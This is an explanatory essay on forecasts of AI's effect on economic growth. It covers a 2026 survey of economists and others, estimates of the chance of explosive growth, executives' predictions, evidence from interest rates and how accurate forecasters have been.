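Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and think tanks, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. Superforecasters are people who have predicted world events unusually accurately in forecasting tournaments. The questions took eight hours on average to answer, and only about 3% of the economists and AI experts contacted completed them.

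Respondents considered three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can finish years of research in months or days and outperform any freelance programmer, and robots can help in any home or factory. AI counts as able to do a task only if it can do it as cheaply and reliably as a person. Economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average.

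The table gives each group's median forecasts of yearly US growth from 2045 to 2049. A typical respondent gave growth a 10% chance of falling below the range in the last column and a 10% chance of rising above it.

| Group | Overall forecast | With rapid AI progress | Range with rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
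| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

All these medians are far below explosive growth, but they don't show how much probability people gave to higher growth. When Karger and colleagues pooled the AI experts' answers for the rapid scenario, they found at least a one-in-ten chance that growth would reach 10% a year or more. They capped growth at 10% to keep a few extreme answers from dominating, so the pooled results don't show how much of that probability lay near 30%.

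The forecasts also cover only the United States, which produces about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates. If US output grew by 5.3% and output in the rest of the world grew by 3%, world output would grow by about 3.6%. Poorer countries might gain more from AI because they could use it to catch up, or they might gain less if they lacked chips and electricity.

Other answers suggest that few respondents pictured an economy run by machines. If AI progress is rapid, the median economist expects 55% of American adults to be working or looking for work in 2050, and 6% of those to be unemployed, so about half of all adults would still have jobs. AI would use only 15% of the country's electricity. The 3.5% forecast is therefore for an economy in which AI can do most jobs but people still do many of them, which makes it weak evidence about growth after full automation.

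The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was that new technologies spread slowly, which is also Jones's reason. Respondents also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. Some doubted that a rich economy could sustain double-digit growth because none ever has, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the results. Slow adoption has to explain most of the gap, since construction delays alone would not hold growth to 3.5%. Binder's ceiling was about 65% a year even with today's average wait for large buildings.

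Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the forecasts may be too close to past growth because the survey displayed historical data prominently.

### Disagreement about AI and about economics

Economists in the survey disagree more about what AI will do to the economy than about how fast AI will progress. Karger and colleagues attribute 19% of the variance in growth forecasts for 2045–49 to disagreement about growth within a given scenario, and only 0.3% to disagreement about which scenario will happen. Most of the rest comes from each economist's own uncertainty.

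The second figure is so small partly because the economists expect rapid AI progress to add only about one percentage point to growth. If so, someone who gives the rapid scenario a 20% chance should forecast only about 0.13 points more growth than someone who gives it a 7% chance.

The scenarios also describe AI only up to 2030. Two economists who agreed about 2030 could still disagree about AI in the 2040s, and the calculation would count that as disagreement about economics. The finding is therefore more convincing for the survey's forecasts to 2030, which show a similar split, than for those to 2050.

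### Probabilities of explosive growth

Researchers who study explosive growth directly consider it much more likely. In 2021 Davidson put the chance of explosive growth this century at more than 10%. He multiplied a chance of more than 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of more than one third that such AI, if it arrives, causes explosive growth. The estimates he considered for human-level AI by 2080 ranged from about 15% to 70%.

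Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about 50%. This estimate covers both steps, although Karger and colleagues describe it as the chance of explosive growth once AI capable of such automation exists. If widespread automation had a 75% chance, the chance of explosive growth after it would be about two thirds.

Cotra's draft implied even higher odds. She put the chance of AI that raises world growth to 20–30% a year at about 50% by 2050 and 80% by 2100.

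These forecasts are personal judgements, and they are not independent. Cotra and Davidson were colleagues at Open Philanthropy, which also funded Erdil and Besiroglu's paper, and Davidson commented on a draft of it. Davidson wrote that he had spent very little time on the bottlenecks that might keep growth below 30%.

Growth experts in an earlier survey that Davidson describes were far more sceptical. All of them thought it 90% likely that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average until 2100. This leaves little room for a long boom, since ten years of 30% growth and 70 years of 2% would average about 5%. But the experts saw growth data only for the twentieth century, received no information about advanced AI, and were not asked about outcomes they considered less than 10% likely.

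### Statements by the heads of AI companies

The heads of AI companies have made predictions about jobs more often than about growth rates. In 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI predicted that whole classes of jobs would disappear while the world became much richer. The same year, Dario Amodei of Anthropic suggested that AI could push unemployment to 10–20% within five years.

A few technology executives have given growth figures. In an October 2024 essay, Dario Amodei of Anthropic called growth of 20% a year in developing countries a dream scenario. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said in February 2025 that the real benchmark for AI was the world economy growing by 10%. In December 2025, Elon Musk of xAI predicted double-digit growth within 12 to 18 months and said triple-digit growth was possible in about five years.

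Only Musk made a forecast that can be checked, since Amodei described a hope and Nadella described a test. Musk predicted double-digit growth by the middle of 2027, but official forecasts for that year are far lower. All these executives run companies that benefit when investors expect AI to transform the economy.

### What interest rates imply

Investors' expectations should affect interest rates. People who expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more. In the standard model, the real interest rate, which is the rate after subtracting inflation, is

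$$r = \rho + \eta g$$

Here $g$ is the expected growth of consumption per person, while $\rho$ (impatience) and $\eta$ (the rate at which extra consumption loses value) are the same as in Binder's saving formula. With $\rho$ at 1% and $\eta$ at 1.5, expected growth of 2% a year gives an interest rate of 4%. Expected growth of 30% a year, which is a continuous rate of 0.26, gives about 40%.

In January 2023 Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or markets were badly wrong. Low rates also count against a widespread expectation that AI will kill everyone, because people who expect to die soon have little reason to save, which should push rates up.

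Bond prices are stronger evidence against near-certain explosive growth than against a modest chance of it. If consumption grew by 30% a year for ten years, people would consume 14 times as much and, with $\eta$ at 1.5, would value an extra dollar about 98% less. A bond that paid out after such a boom would therefore be worth very little to them. A 10% chance of the boom would lower the price of a 30-year bond by about 10%, which raises its yield by only 0.35 percentage points. A 50% chance would raise the yield by about 2.3 points. A 10% chance would be hard to detect in bond prices, but a 50% chance of explosive growth within 30 years should be visible if the standard model is right.

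Recent evidence casts doubt on the model. Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied US government bonds around 30 release dates of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. Yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and were still lower about six weeks later. The falls were concentrated around releases after which users of the forecasting website Metaculus expected general AI sooner.

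In the standard model, this would mean that good news about AI made investors expect slower growth or see extreme outcomes, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, as less likely. Andrews and Farboodi also list explanations that are compatible with faster growth. AI might enrich people who own shares at the expense of those who rely on safe bonds, or it might improve the government's finances and so make its debt safer. They cannot tell from their data which of these explanations is right.

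The economist Caleb Maresca has built two models that give opposite results for interest rates. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) finds that people would compete to own more wealth before AI took over paid work, which could push one-year interest rates to 10–16%. In his newer model, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), growth rises from 2% to 11% a year but the interest rate on safe loans falls to nearly zero. Unless economists establish which model is closer to the truth, low interest rates are weak evidence that investors expect slow growth.

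### How accurate forecasters have been

Most forecasters have recently underestimated AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, AI experts were closer but still expected progress to be too slow, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had reached $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve a famous open mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, until around 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years.

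Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast for the best AI score on a very hard mathematics test was 40%, close to the actual 40.7%. On a cybersecurity test, the median forecast was 20 points too low.

These errors concern AI and the revenue of AI companies, but forecasts of total output have been much more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP by now, and the OECD puts world growth in 2026 at 3.2%. This is weak support for the economists' long-run forecasts, however, because someone who expects explosive growth in the 2030s could also have expected ordinary growth in 2026.

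An AI boom could also be well under way before it had much effect on world growth. Annual AI revenue of $100 billion is less than 0.1% of world output. If that revenue tripled every year and all of it were additional output, it would add about 0.2 percentage points to world growth in the first year, 0.5 in the second, 1.5 in the third and more than 4 in the fourth. The actual effect would be smaller because some of the revenue would replace other spending.

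Todd's findings are a reason to give the rapid scenario more than a 14% chance, but not to change the growth forecasts for that scenario, which depend on how quickly firms and households would use the technology. Karger and colleagues compared their results with those of another panel, surveyed in February 2026, whose members thought rapid progress was more likely but made similar economic forecasts. Nobody has a track record of predicting growth in an economy where machines can do most work, so past accuracy cannot settle whether the economists' growth forecasts are too low.

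### Expected growth and possible growth

Expert forecasts cover things that calculations from physics or production data leave out, such as whether hospitals will let AI treat patients, whether voters will accept new power lines and whether factory owners will keep reinvesting their profits. Economists who have studied how firms adopted electricity and computers know something about these questions, and their forecasts are a good reason to doubt that growth would jump as soon as capable AI existed.

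These forecasts cannot establish a physical limit on growth, because they reflect both how fast the economy could grow and how likely people are to make it grow that fast. Someone could accept that factories can double their output every 1.2 years and still forecast 3.5% growth because they expect governments to refuse the permits. Karger and colleagues asked what would happen, not how fast the economy could grow. Many respondents also based their answers on past growth rates and construction times, so treating their forecasts as separate confirmation would count the same evidence twice.
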